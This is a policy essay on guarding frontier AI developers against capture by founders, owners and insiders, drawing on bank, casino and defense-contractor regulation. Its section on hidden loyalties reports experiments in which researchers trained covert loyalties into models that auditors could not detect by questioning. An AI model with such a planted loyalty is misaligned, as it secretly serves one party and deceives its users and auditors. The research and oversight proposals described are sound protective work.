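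If xAI had required two approvers, the February change to Grok would have needed a colleague's agreement. But if Musk had wanted the change, a colleague whose job depended on him would probably have agreed. For the most sensitive actions, the second approver should work for the board's safety committee. If the law protects that committee's independence, the founder doesn't control it.

A second rule would require records that executives cannot delete. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends tamper-proof logs as part of a developer's security. The logs could show who used which version of a model, who changed its instructions and who started a training run. The safety committee should hold its own copy, since a chief executive might otherwise order the staff who run the logs to erase them.

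The published rules for a model's behavior should also apply to the versions used inside the company. Researchers sometimes need a model without safeguards, for example to test whether it could help someone make a weapon. They could get access for a stated purpose and a limited time. Everyone else, including the chief executive, would use a version that refused to help anyone seize power.

Overseers would need access to the same models as executives. Otherwise, the committee's staff would have to search millions of log entries with a weaker model than the people they were checking could use.

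### Audits for hidden loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or organization's interests without telling its users or auditors. It might give that person slightly better advice than it gives his rivals, or overlook evidence against him. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to handle open loyalties, but hidden ones require technical solutions.

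Auditors can't rely on questioning a model to find hidden loyalties. In 2026, Lamerton and Roger trained small loyalties into versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them apart from normal ones, even when they knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe another experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only if they had the model's weights and training data.

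Researchers planted the goals in these experiments. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models were not yet capable of the most sophisticated kind of loyalty, in which a model schemes for its master in any situation. But the results already suggest that a legal right to question a finished model is not enough. Auditors also need to see how the company trained it, which is another reason to keep complete records.

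### What the law and company policies require

By late 2026 no law required all of these rules, and none of the leading developers appeared to have adopted all of them.

| Proposed rule | Closest legal duty | Example from a company |
|---|---|---|
| More than one approver | A security plan that covers insiders | xAI's review of changes to Grok's prompt |
| Records executives cannot delete | None | No clear public commitment |
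| Behavior rules that bind internal versions | None | Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but only for general-access models |
| Equal access for overseers | The EU's power to demand access to a model for evaluation | OpenAI's safety committee, which has a right to information |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | None | Anthropic's tests of its monitoring on deliberately misaligned models |

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately. This is the closest thing to a published rule against capture, but the constitution doesn't cover some of Anthropic's specialized models, which outsiders know least about.

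California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders (Mayer Brown, 2025). This requirement would not cover a change to a prompt, which does not modify the weights. It also might not cover a change the chief executive ordered, because he could say he had authorized it.

The law also requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The statute counts a model that evades its developer's control as one such risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A model that secretly serves the developer's founder is still under control, so it would usually count only if he used it for another listed harm, such as making a biological weapon.

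Developers must send California regular summaries of these assessments, but not the underlying data. Kwon and Casper point out that the state has no independent way to verify the summaries. A developer must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define the word. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

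Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to protect their models against insiders, but the code requires a detailed report on a model only when the company puts it on the market.

Even companies that want to protect their models can't yet do so fully. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it would need better security than it had to defend against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working with a foreign intelligence service. A chief executive would be even harder to stop, because he can change the security team's orders.

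Congress could widen the gap. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If such a law covered only model releases, it could remove the few state duties that apply to internal use.

### Who gets Claude Mythos

Companies also have wide discretion over which outsiders receive a powerful model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners but withheld it from the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself.

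This made sense for safety because the partners could start fixing flaws before criminals had a similar tool. But Anthropic chose the partners, and no frontier AI law required it to publish its criteria or explain a refusal. A software company with early access could repair its products while a competitor's stayed vulnerable.

In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards. It still offers a less restricted Mythos model to selected organizations. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the current version.

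Even if Anthropic uses this discretion fairly, someone else could abuse it. A founder could give a hacking model to a political ally's company and call that company a security partner. A law could require developers to publish their criteria for choosing recipients, give the safety committee a full list of recipients, and record the reason for each refusal. The law should leave the choice of recipients to the company, because officials could use that power to reward their own allies.

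### Research speed and security

The main objection to these rules is that they would slow research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how much of this research AI agents now do. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and its Claude sessions spent around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Requiring a second person to approve every action would make the wait much longer.

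People could not read all the records either. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them. AI would have to do most of the searching, and the safety committee should choose its own monitoring models, because someone who could alter the company's models might also be able to alter the company's monitors.

Approval would be much less burdensome if it covered only rare and important actions. Suppose a company makes 100 changes a week to public prompts, helpful-only access and the training that shapes a model's loyalties. If two people each spend 15 minutes reviewing every change, the reviews take 50 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. Some changes would need longer, and waiting for an approver could delay a project by a day. This is a small burden for a company with thousands of employees.

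The approvers would have to be people. AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start letting agents approve major decisions. If agents could approve changes, an executive who controlled the agents could supply both approvals alone.

Stricter access would limit the damage a spy could do by recruiting one employee. But the records would contain trade secrets and possibly dangerous research, so thieves would want them too. Auditors with access to the weights would be additional insiders, but they could work on the company's own computers, under the same logging rules as its staff, so nobody would have to send them a copy of the model. Delaney and colleagues also recommend giving regulators details of insider safeguards confidentially, since a malicious employee could use a public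 description as a guide.

### Loyalty to the government

Secret loyalties could also serve the president or another official. Dillingham and colleagues argue that federal evaluators have good reason to look for models that favor a company or foreign power, but little reason to look for ones that favor the administration they work for.

A company might bias its model without any pressure from the administration if it thought this would help it win a Pentagon contract. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each.

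Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models that government offices use. The team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. It would help less when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, because its leaders might be reluctant to embarrass the president. A law should therefore also let independent auditors examine the models' weights and training records.

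## Approval of owners, from BCCI to Wynn Resorts

Access rules limit what people inside an AI company can do with its models, but a new owner could rewrite the rules and replace the staff who enforce them. Buyers of banks and casinos have had to show for decades that they are fit to own them, but federal law doesn't require this of buyers of AI developers.

### How regulators vet a buyer

The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 applies to people who want a large stake in an American bank. The Federal Reserve's rules, in eCFR's *Transactions requiring prior notice*, require a buyer to give 60 days' written notice before acquiring 25% or more of any class of voting shares. The Federal Reserve also presumes that a buyer gains control at 10% if the bank has registered its securities under federal law or if nobody else would hold more, though the buyer can try to rebut this. The Federal Deposit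 Insurance Corporation, which supervises many state banks, treats options and convertible securities as voting shares, according to FDIC (2024), so a buyer can't avoid the rules by purchasing a right to the shares instead.

People who act together must add up their stakes. If three investors each buy 9% of a bank and agree to vote the same way, they together hold 27% and must give notice. Investors who knowingly work in parallel toward control count as a group even without a formal agreement. The Federal Reserve presumes that close relatives act together.

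The regulator investigates the buyers' competence, experience, integrity and finances. It can refuse if it finds a danger to the bank, its depositors or the public, if the purchase would reduce competition, or if the buyers withhold information. If it doesn't object before the review period ends, which it can extend, the purchase can go ahead. A rejected buyer can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

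Britain's test is similar but starts at a lower threshold. Buyers of banks and insurers need approval for a 10% stake, and again at 20%, 30% and 50%. Regulators have 60 working days to decide, though they can pause that period to ask for information, and they can attach conditions.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters and satellite operators, has much more discretion. Any transfer of control over a license holder needs its approval, and it asks whether the transfer serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity." It has no binding deadline for most of these decisions.

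### How BCCI secretly bought First American

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated mainly from London but held its charters in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so no regulator oversaw the whole bank. In the late 1970s it wanted to buy an American bank and doubted that regulators would let it.

Between December 1977 and February 1978, BCCI's agents bought almost 20% of Financial General Bankshares, a Washington banking group, in the names of four Middle Eastern clients. Each client held slightly less than 5%, the level at which securities law required disclosure. A federal court found that the buyers had probably broken that law by acting as a group without disclosing it. BCCI's clients then applied to buy the whole company through a new holding company, CCAH. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, this purchase required the Federal Reserve's approval, not just notice.

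The Federal Reserve suspected that BCCI was behind the purchase and repeatedly asked about it. The applicants promised that the investors would use their own money and that BCCI would own no shares. At a hearing in April 1981, their lawyer Clark Clifford, a former secretary of defense, said that BCCI had no function of any kind in the deal. The CIA and the State Department raised no objection to the investors. But according to *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 Senate report, the Federal Reserve neglected to ask either agency about BCCI itself. It approved the purchase in August 1981, and the acquired company became First American Bankshares the next year.

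According to the Federal Reserve (1991), BCCI lent clients the money for their shares and agreed privately that they didn't have to repay it. The clients let BCCI vote or sell the shares in return for fees and protection against losses. Kamal Adham, a Saudi businessman, was the largest investor on paper. He told the Federal Reserve he would use his own money, then borrowed $13.1 million from BCCI. In December 1982 BCCI bought 15,050 of his 19,050 shares and left them in his name. BCCI secretly controlled at least a quarter of CCAH in 1982 and about 60% by 1991.

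Other clients who lent their names included rulers of several emirates, according to *BCCI in the United States*, another chapter of the Senate report. Their wealth made it easier to believe they were investing for themselves.

For years after the approval, the Federal Reserve did little checking. The CIA told the Treasury Department in 1985 and 1986 that BCCI owned First American, but the Treasury didn't pass this on. In December 1988 a tax investigator warned the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve questioned First American's managers, accepted their denials and ended its review in February 1989. Eight days later it let First American buy another bank.

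The truth came out because Manhattan's district attorney was investigating BCCI. In November 1990 his office told the Federal Reserve about an auditor's report on large loans secured by CCAH's shares. In July 1991 regulators closed BCCI and the Federal Reserve announced a $200 million penalty. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Clifford, who had become First American's chairman, resigned in August and denied knowing about BCCI's direct links to the bank. He settled with the Federal Reserve (1998) without admitting its allegations.

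BCCI had controlled First American, the largest bank in Washington, D.C., for about nine years. It steered some of the bank's decisions, including a costly expansion into New York, but investigators found only limited evidence that it got special treatment from the bank. Someone who secretly controlled an AI developer could do more harm in much less time, because they might want only a copy of a model's weights.

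BCCI lied about who owned the shares, so a lower ownership threshold would not have stopped it. The Federal Reserve needed to trace the money before the purchase and every year afterward. An AI regulator would have the same problem with private developers, whose investors often pool their money in companies set up to hold a single investment. A foreign government could fund five such companies, each with 4% of a developer, and end up with 20%. The law should require large investors to show where their money came from, and treat investors with the same hidden backer as one owner.

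### What happened to Steve Wynn and his company

Casino regulators vet owners before granting a license and can vet them again at any time. In December 2013 the Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2013) unanimously found Wynn Resorts' local subsidiary and the people behind it, including founder Steve Wynn, suitable to apply for a casino license. The same year, it rejected Ourway Realty, which wanted to run the state's only slots parlor (Young, 2019).

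However, the investigators missed a $7.5 million settlement that Wynn had reached in 2005 with a salon worker who accused him of rape. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's chief investigator explained at its *234 Public Hearing* (2018) that nobody had filed a lawsuit over the accusation, and that the company had kept the settlement from her staff on a lawyer's advice. Suitability investigations had traditionally looked at finances, criminal records and links to organized crime.

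On January 26, 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported allegations of sexual misconduct by Wynn going back decades. Wynn has denied them (Los Angeles Times, 2019). He resigned as chairman and chief executive eleven days after the article, without severance pay. By late March he had sold his entire 11.8% stake, worth about $2.2 billion, according to Wynn Resorts' submission to the commission (2019). In 2023 he agreed to pay Nevada $10 million and to stay out of its casino industry permanently, although he may hold a passive stake of less than 5% in a licensed company (The Nevada Independent's *Gaming regulators accept $10M fine on Steve Wynn to conclude ‘sordid affair’*).

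Wynn Resorts paid $55 million in fines. Nevada fined it $20 million because executives had failed to investigate complaints over 11 years, according to The Nevada Independent's *Gaming Commission assesses Wynn Resorts a record-setting $20 million fine* (2019). Massachusetts fined it $35 million, less than two days' revenue by WGBH's calculation (2019). The company kept its license in both states. But Massachusetts also fined the new chief executive $500,000, imposed an independent monitor, and required the company to keep the chair and chief executive jobs separate for the license's 15-year term, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *MGC Issues Decision and Order Regarding Suitability of Wynn Resorts*.

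Massachusetts required licensees to remain suitable after approval and to report anything that affected their suitability. The commission could therefore reopen its 2013 finding as soon as the article appeared, and it could punish the company for its silence. Its rules also required casino companies to have a way to force an unsuitable owner to sell.

The regulators still needed a newspaper to find the evidence. Wynn also left before either state had ruled on him, so the scandal alone might have forced him out. A founder with most of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, could more easily wait for a scandal to pass, so a regulator's power to make him sell would matter more than it did at Wynn Resorts.

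In 1980 New Jersey's casino commission forced out Clifford and Stuart Perlman, who had co-founded the company behind Caesars and led its board. The commission found them unsuitable and licensed the company on condition that they left. This approach would suit an AI developer, because it removes the owner without closing the company or giving the government control of its models.

But insiders can also use a suitability rule against each other. In 2012 the board of Wynn Resorts declared its largest shareholder, Kazuo Okada, unsuitable and forced him to give up his stake at a discount. Six years later the company paid $2.4 billion to settle the dispute. At an AI developer, only a regulator or a court should be able to declare a shareholder unsuitable, so that a founder can't use the rule to remove a rival.

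### Musk's bid for OpenAI and the SpaceX merger

In February 2025, Elon Musk, xAI and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI (Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*). The investors included Baron Capital Group and Valor Management, according to Value the Markets' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer within days (Ghaffary and Metz (2025), *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*), so the bid never reached the stage where regulators would have had to approve it.

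If OpenAI's board had accepted Musk's bid, federal antitrust officials would have asked whether combining OpenAI with xAI would reduce competition. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the price or the effect on OpenAI's charitable mission. Neither review would have tested whether Musk was fit to control OpenAI.

A law modeled on the bank rules would have made Musk and his fellow bidders apply as a group and show where their money came from. Officials could have asked why xAI had dropped its public benefit status the year before. But their decision might have depended on timing. They could have been friendly to the application in February, when Musk made the bid and was working for President Trump, and hostile to it by June, when the two were feuding in public.

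The merger of xAI and SpaceX a year later created a company valued at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Large mergers normally require an antitrust filing, but deals between companies that the same person controls are exempt, according to Consilium Law, a legal website. This exemption probably covered the merger if Musk already controlled both companies. The Federal Trade Commission cleared Tesla's plan to swap its xAI investment for less than 1% of SpaceX, and the filing listed Musk as the seller (Capital Brief's *Tesla gets the green light for converting xAI investment into SpaceX*). Officials may therefore have reviewed Tesla's stake but not the merger itself.

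| | Bid for OpenAI, 2025 | xAI and SpaceX, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust review | Needed if OpenAI had accepted | Probably exempt |
| Charity law | Two attorneys general could have gone to court | Did not apply |
| Test of the owner's fitness | None | None |
| What a fit-and-proper law would add | A joint application from all the bidders | A review of SpaceX as xAI's new parent, if the law covered parent companies |

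Copying the bank rules unchanged would have done little about SpaceX's merger with xAI, because those rules generally exempt people who already have lawful control. If the law also covered new parent companies, a regulator could have asked how SpaceX would handle xAI's debts, which Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) put at billions of dollars. To cover Musk himself, the law would have to vet existing owners as well as buyers, as casino regulators do when they license a company.

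### What New York will require owners to disclose

New York's RAISE Act requires disclosure of some owners but gives the state no power to reject them. From January 1, 2027, a large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

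A private developer has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A developer that is publicly traded, or whose ultimate parent is, has to list only owners of at least 50%. This makes the rule much weaker for most of the largest companies. Musk held slightly less than half of SpaceX's stock in June 2026, so if "interest" means stock rather than votes, he might not have to be named in the statement. Securities law already makes large shareholders of listed companies public, which limits the harm.

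The penalty for missing or false information is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Someone who secretly bought a stake in a developer would pay that to stay hidden.

### Who would judge fitness?

The act's new office will be part of New York's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already vets people who want to control banks and insurers, so it has staff who know how to trace ownership. But a single state would have trouble forcing the sale of a company based elsewhere. A federal regulator could do it more easily, though it would also be more exposed to pressure from a president who wanted a favor from the buyer.

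In 2025, Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over a CBS interview. Three weeks later, the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. Paramount said the settlement had nothing to do with the approval. Even if that is true, the buyer of an AI developer could face pressure in a similar review to promise that its models would treat the president favorably.

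Vague grounds for refusal, such as the applicant's "reputation," which Massachusetts considers, would make it easier for a government to block buyers who had criticized it. An AI law should list specific grounds, such as a fraud conviction, lying to the regulator, hiding the source of money, or secretly altering a model for personal benefit. It should also ban conditions on what models may say. The regulator would have 60 days to investigate and object, and the purchase could go ahead if it missed that deadline. If it did object, a court would decide whether to block the purchase.

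Some people who should not run an AI company would pass this narrow test. An ambitious founder with a clean record would pass, for example. To reject him, officials would have to predict that he might one day seize power, which is the kind of judgment they could most easily abuse. Other checks, such as a safety committee and access logs, would have to guard against that risk.

Forcing an existing owner to sell would be harder than blocking a purchase. Wynn's successor placed about two-thirds of his shares with two investment firms. Musk's stake in SpaceX is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a quick sale would hurt every other shareholder. A court could suspend an unfit owner's voting rights immediately and give him several years to sell. In the meantime, the other shareholders would elect the board, so the government wouldn't gain the votes.

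### Control without shares

A supplier or lender can influence an AI developer without owning any of it. Suppose one company provides 60% of a developer's computing power and can cancel the contract on 30 days' notice. The supplier could demand private use of an unreleased model, and the developer might agree because it couldn't replace that computing power within 30 days.

Ownership thresholds would miss this, as well as Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google, whose shares have no votes. Bank law defines control more broadly, to include the power to direct a bank's management or policies, directly or indirectly, as the Federal Reserve explains in its guidance. Massachusetts goes further with casinos and can require lenders to pass the same test as owners.

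A rule aimed at particular contract terms would be better than a full fitness test for every lender, which would slow down an industry that borrows constantly. The law could require developers to file their largest computing and loan contracts with the regulator, and to get approval for any term that gave an outsider a say over releases, senior appointments or access to unreleased models. It could also require major suppliers to give several months' notice before cutting off computing power, which would make the threat of a cutoff much less effective.

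A lender may also become an owner by taking a developer's shares if the main shareholder borrows against them and can't repay. The Federal Reserve guards against this at banks by treating anyone who acquires a defaulted loan secured by a bank's voting shares as if they were acquiring the shares. An AI law should apply the same rule to loans secured by a developer's model weights, since a lender who seized the weights could run the models without controlling the company.

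## BAE Systems and the rules for foreign-owned defense contractors

Bank and casino regulators who distrust an owner can block a purchase or force a sale. When a foreign company owns an American defense contractor, the Pentagon can instead let the owner keep its shares and profits but take away some or all of its power to run the contractor. A law on AI developers could treat a controlling founder or investor similarly.

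BAE Systems, a British arms company, owns BAE Systems, Inc., which does classified work for the US military. The parent wants a profit from the American company and a say in its business. The US government wants the company's products but doesn't want a foreign owner to see classified designs or disrupt a classified program. Mitigation of foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) is meant to satisfy both the parent and the government.

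The rules, in section 117.11 of the federal industrial security regulations (eCFR), apply when a foreign interest could use its power over a company to get classified information or to harm work on a classified contract. That power can come from shares, a contract or influence over the choice of directors. Such a company can't get a security clearance until it has protective measures in place. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, approves the measures for most contractors.

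### Five ways to limit an owner

The regulation describes five instruments for foreign ownership, from weakest to strongest:

| | What triggers it | Who sits on the board | What the owner may still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director | The usual directors | How to vote its own shares |
| Security control agreement | The owner is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company | The owner's representative and at least one outside director, among others | How to vote its shares, with a voice on the board |
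| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | Usually three outside directors, one or two company officers, and one or two representatives of the owner | Most business matters, but without a majority on the board |
| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Three proxy holders and anyone they elect | Only whether to approve a few major steps, such as a merger |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | Three trustees and anyone they elect | The same as under a proxy agreement |

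A board resolution is little more than a promise. The directors name the foreign shareholder and certify every year that it won't get classified information. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British investor with 10% of the votes and no right to a board seat. A Danish company with 25% of the votes and a seat would need a security control agreement.

Outside directors are US citizens living in the United States, with security clearances and no previous involvement with the company or its owner. The owner selects them, but the government must approve them. Under a special security agreement, they oversee the owner's decisions but do not replace the owner.

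The company's officers and the owner's representatives may be able to outvote the outside directors. On a board with two officers, two representatives and three outside directors, they would win by four votes to three if they voted together. With only one officer and one representative, the outside directors would win by three to two.

A proxy agreement takes away much more of the owner's control. The proxy holders vote the owner's shares as they see fit. They need the owner's approval only to sell the company's main assets, pledge its assets or stock as security, merge, reorganize or dissolve the company, or file for bankruptcy. A voting trust works in almost the same way, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares.

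Foreign owners accept the stronger instruments, proxy agreements and voting trusts, because they make a company eligible for more work. With either one, the company doesn't need a national interest determination, a finding that a company with a special security agreement may need before it can see top secret or other especially sensitive information.

### How BAE's agreement works

BAE Systems, Inc. has a special security agreement with its parent and the US government. Its outside directors are retired or former members of the US armed forces and intelligence agencies, according to BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Jonathan Greenert, a retired admiral who once led the US Navy, chairs the board (BAE Systems, *Outside Directors*).

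The agreement ranks the directors' duties, unlike Delaware's public benefit corporation law. The outside directors must put US national security first, and serve the interests of the company and its shareholders only where these don't conflict with it. The agreement also overrides any of the parent's policies that conflict with it.

A permanent board committee, the government security committee, oversees compliance. Its members are the outside directors and the company officers on the board who have clearances. Managers need the chairman's agreement to appoint or replace the company's security officer, who advises the committee and works under its authority.

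If an engineer from the British parent wants to visit one of the American company's radar laboratories, the committee decides how much notice he must give. The technology control plan limits what he can see and may require a special badge, an escort or a separate work area. The electronic communications plan separates the two companies' networks, so he can't open the laboratory's files after he returns home. It also covers telephone and video calls.

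The two companies generally can't share an address. If one provides services to the other, such as payroll, DCSA must approve a plan that controls the arrangement. The American company's chief executive tells the parent's board about customers only as far as national security allows.

DCSA meets the committee at least once a year. The chairman must also submit an annual report describing every breach, deliberate or not, and any changes in senior staff or ownership. The agreement expires after five years, which gives the government a chance to renegotiate it.

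DCSA invalidates the clearance of a contractor that won't accept suitable measures, and can revoke it entirely if no measure would protect the secrets. The contractor then can't win new classified contracts. That would be a disaster for a company that depends on defense work, so the government rarely needs another penalty to get an owner to agree to the measures.

### What the outside directors did

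The closest study of how these directors behave is *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined 13 of the 54 contractors then under voting trusts, proxy agreements or special security agreements, plus one with a unique arrangement. It didn't name them or try to establish whether any secrets had leaked.

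Directors were active in both management and security at only two of the companies. At most of the others, they thought their job was to make sure security policies existed and to attend four meetings a year, for which the companies paid them between $1,500 and $75,000. When officials suggested that directors at two companies monitor more closely, some refused, saying they had held important positions and that such detailed work wasn't their role.

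Owners found ways around the agreements. Under one proxy agreement, proxy holders were supposed to run the company independently, but its foreign parent rejected the company's strategic plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan included more collaboration with the parent. Another company under a proxy agreement owed its parent more than the company was worth, and would probably have gone out of business without the loans.

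At a company with a special security agreement, the owners replaced two presidents in a row. The first said they had fired him for trying to enforce the agreement. The owners blamed poor performance, and the outside directors agreed. The owners may have been right, but the case shows how easily whoever controls a company can give a business reason for removing someone who gets in the way.

Some directors also had conflicting jobs. One proxy holder was his company's part-time chief executive and earned about $272,000 a year, compared with a proxy holder's stipend of $50,000. When investigators looked into possible breaches at that company, the proxy holders refused to let them interview employees without supervision, citing their fiduciary duty. A clear ranking of duties, like the one in BAE's agreement, makes that excuse much harder to use.

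The system worked better at another company, where the president overruled a security officer who wanted a new safeguard. The officer complained to the outside directors, who required the safeguard and let the managers think the idea had come from the directors, which protected him from retaliation. But he had to trust the directors enough to approach them, and GAO doubted that every security officer would.

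### Nine years later and thirty years later

The next major audit of foreign-owned contractors, GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005), was harsher on the government. It found that DCSA's predecessor relied on contractors to report their own foreign ties and didn't know how many of them were under protective measures. One company seems to have had access to secrets without protective measures for at least six months after a foreign buyer acquired it. At another, a foreign citizen had sat on the board for 15 months before GAO's auditors told the agency.

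Field offices also differed in how readily they suspended clearances. Some said they would do so as soon as they learned that a contractor had a foreign owner and no protective measures in place, while others rarely did if the contractor was cooperating. GAO warned that the agency would keep operating on "blind faith" unless it collected better information. The Pentagon rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and accepted part of the other.

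The Pentagon later changed its mind about many of GAO's earlier recommendations on contractor security. By 2018 it had carried out 13 of the 16, according to GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018), and had become better at spotting foreign influence. But its inspectors had not reviewed security at about 60% of cleared facilities in fiscal 2016.

Inspections are still far behind schedule. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), DCSA oversees more than 12,500 facilities but completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal 2025, less than 40% of the number it was supposed to conduct. Although these figures cover all cleared contractors, DCSA lists foreign-influenced facilities that go more than 18 months without a review among its main risks. Its officials say they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year that a review is late.

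In 2023, DCSA asked for hundreds more staff. As of September 2025, the Pentagon had not adopted any of the options DCSA proposed. DCSA now offers training for outside directors and trustees, which might help with the passivity GAO found in 1996.

### Looser rules for allies, wider rules for contractors

The limits on special security agreements have weakened over time. In 1996, 12 of the 33 companies with such agreements were working under exceptions that let them see the most sensitive information. A 2018 law exempted qualifying companies in the "National Technology and Industrial Base" from needing a national interest determination (GAO, *Department of Defense*, 2021). That base includes companies from a few close allies, including Britain.

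In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending the rules to most defense contracts above $5 million, even if they involve no classified information (Federal Register, 2026). Bidders would have to disclose their owners, and those with risky foreign ties would have to agree to reduce the risk within 90 days of winning a contract. The Pentagon estimates that this could affect 37,740 companies, based on rough assumptions such as five subcontractors for each contractor. Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026) calls the change significant because the requirements have historically covered only classified contracts.

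Ordinary commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior official decided that a contract put national security at risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. An AI model that handles military data could easily meet that test. The plan would still cover only foreign influence, so it would not address an American founder's influence.

### Putting a founder in the parent's place

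Suppose Congress required Meta to sign an agreement like BAE's, with Mark Zuckerberg in the position of the foreign parent. He would keep his shares, his profits and his seat on the board, but his votes could no longer choose most of the directors. Decisions about Meta's AI might divide like this:

| Stay with the founder | Pass to the outside directors | Need both |
|---|---|---|
| Products, prices and advertising | Who may use unreleased or unrestricted models | Selling the AI business |
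| Most hiring and budgets | Changes to a model's loyalties or safety limits | Sending model weights to another company |
| Research priorities | Hiring and firing the heads of security and audit | Cutting the security budget |
| When to propose a release | Investigations of the founder | |

A sale would need approval from both the founder and the outside directors. The founder has a fair claim to decide what happens to his property, as foreign owners do under a proxy agreement, and the outside directors would have to check who was getting the models. The outside directors could delay a release, as a safety committee could, but they couldn't order one.

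A proxy agreement would go much further. Three proxy holders would vote Zuckerberg's shares, choose the board and have the power to dismiss him as chief executive. This is too severe for a founder who has done nothing wrong. It would make more sense after a court found that he had misused Meta's models, because he could keep the value of his shares without a rushed sale.

The law could apply the weaker instruments to smaller investors. An investor with a board seat but no control would accept an outside director alongside its own, and one with no seat would need only a board resolution. But the law should consider an investor's veto rights as well as its votes when judging how much control it has. In 1996 GAO described a contractor in which four foreign investors together owned 49%. Any one of their directors could block 16 kinds of decision, including the annual budget. The Pentagon's security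 agency wanted stronger protection, but senior officials decided a weaker agreement was enough.

The biggest practical difference is that a foreign parent is outside the company, while a founder usually runs it. BAE's rules on visits and networks are designed for an owner whose staff work somewhere else. Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, so limits on visits wouldn't restrict him, and the engineers who control access to the models answer to him.

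One solution would be to put the models in a subsidiary with its own board, staff and computer network. The Pentagon can already require a contractor to separate the unit that does classified work. Zuckerberg could run Meta's social networks and buy access to the subsidiary's models as a customer. Google and SpaceX could do the same because they have other businesses. But AI is Anthropic's whole business, so its founders would have to give up either their executive jobs or some of their power over the models.

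A separate subsidiary would still need its parent's money and computing power. SpaceX, for example, could refuse to pay for the next xAI training run until xAI's outside directors became more cooperative, much as the foreign parent in GAO's audit used its approval of a strategic plan as leverage. The law could reduce this pressure by requiring the parent to commit money and computing power two years ahead.

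Company officers should not sit on the committee that controls access to the models, even though they sit on the equivalent committee at BAE. American officers at a foreign-owned contractor may be somewhat independent of its owner, but officers at Meta or SpaceX would be checking the man they owe their jobs to.

Outside directors would also need protection from dismissal. In 1996 the special security agreements that GAO examined let owners replace any director for any reason, although the Pentagon was adding a requirement for its approval. Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, warn owners that it is now hard to remove a problematic outside director, who may complain to the government about improper control. The same difficulty would help protect a director who is investigating a founder.

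### Would it work without the clearance?

A contractor asks for a clearance and accepts the conditions that come with it, but Zuckerberg could turn down secret work. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies were each worth at most about 1% of what Meta spent that year on its virtual-reality division, so the threat of losing one would not persuade him to give up control of the board.

Congress would therefore have to require frontier AI developers to adopt the arrangement and find another penalty, such as letting a court suspend the founder's votes. Founders would fight this much harder than foreign companies fight FOCI mitigation. A foreign buyer usually knows the conditions before it buys a contractor, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk built their companies under rules that let them keep control.

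The Pentagon is also the customer for the secret work, so it has a direct interest in keeping the secrets safe, but no such interest in preventing a developer's models from serving the administration. As a customer, it might prefer a founder who gives it whatever it asks for. Its unlawful retaliation against Anthropic is a good reason not to put it in charge of a similar system for AI.

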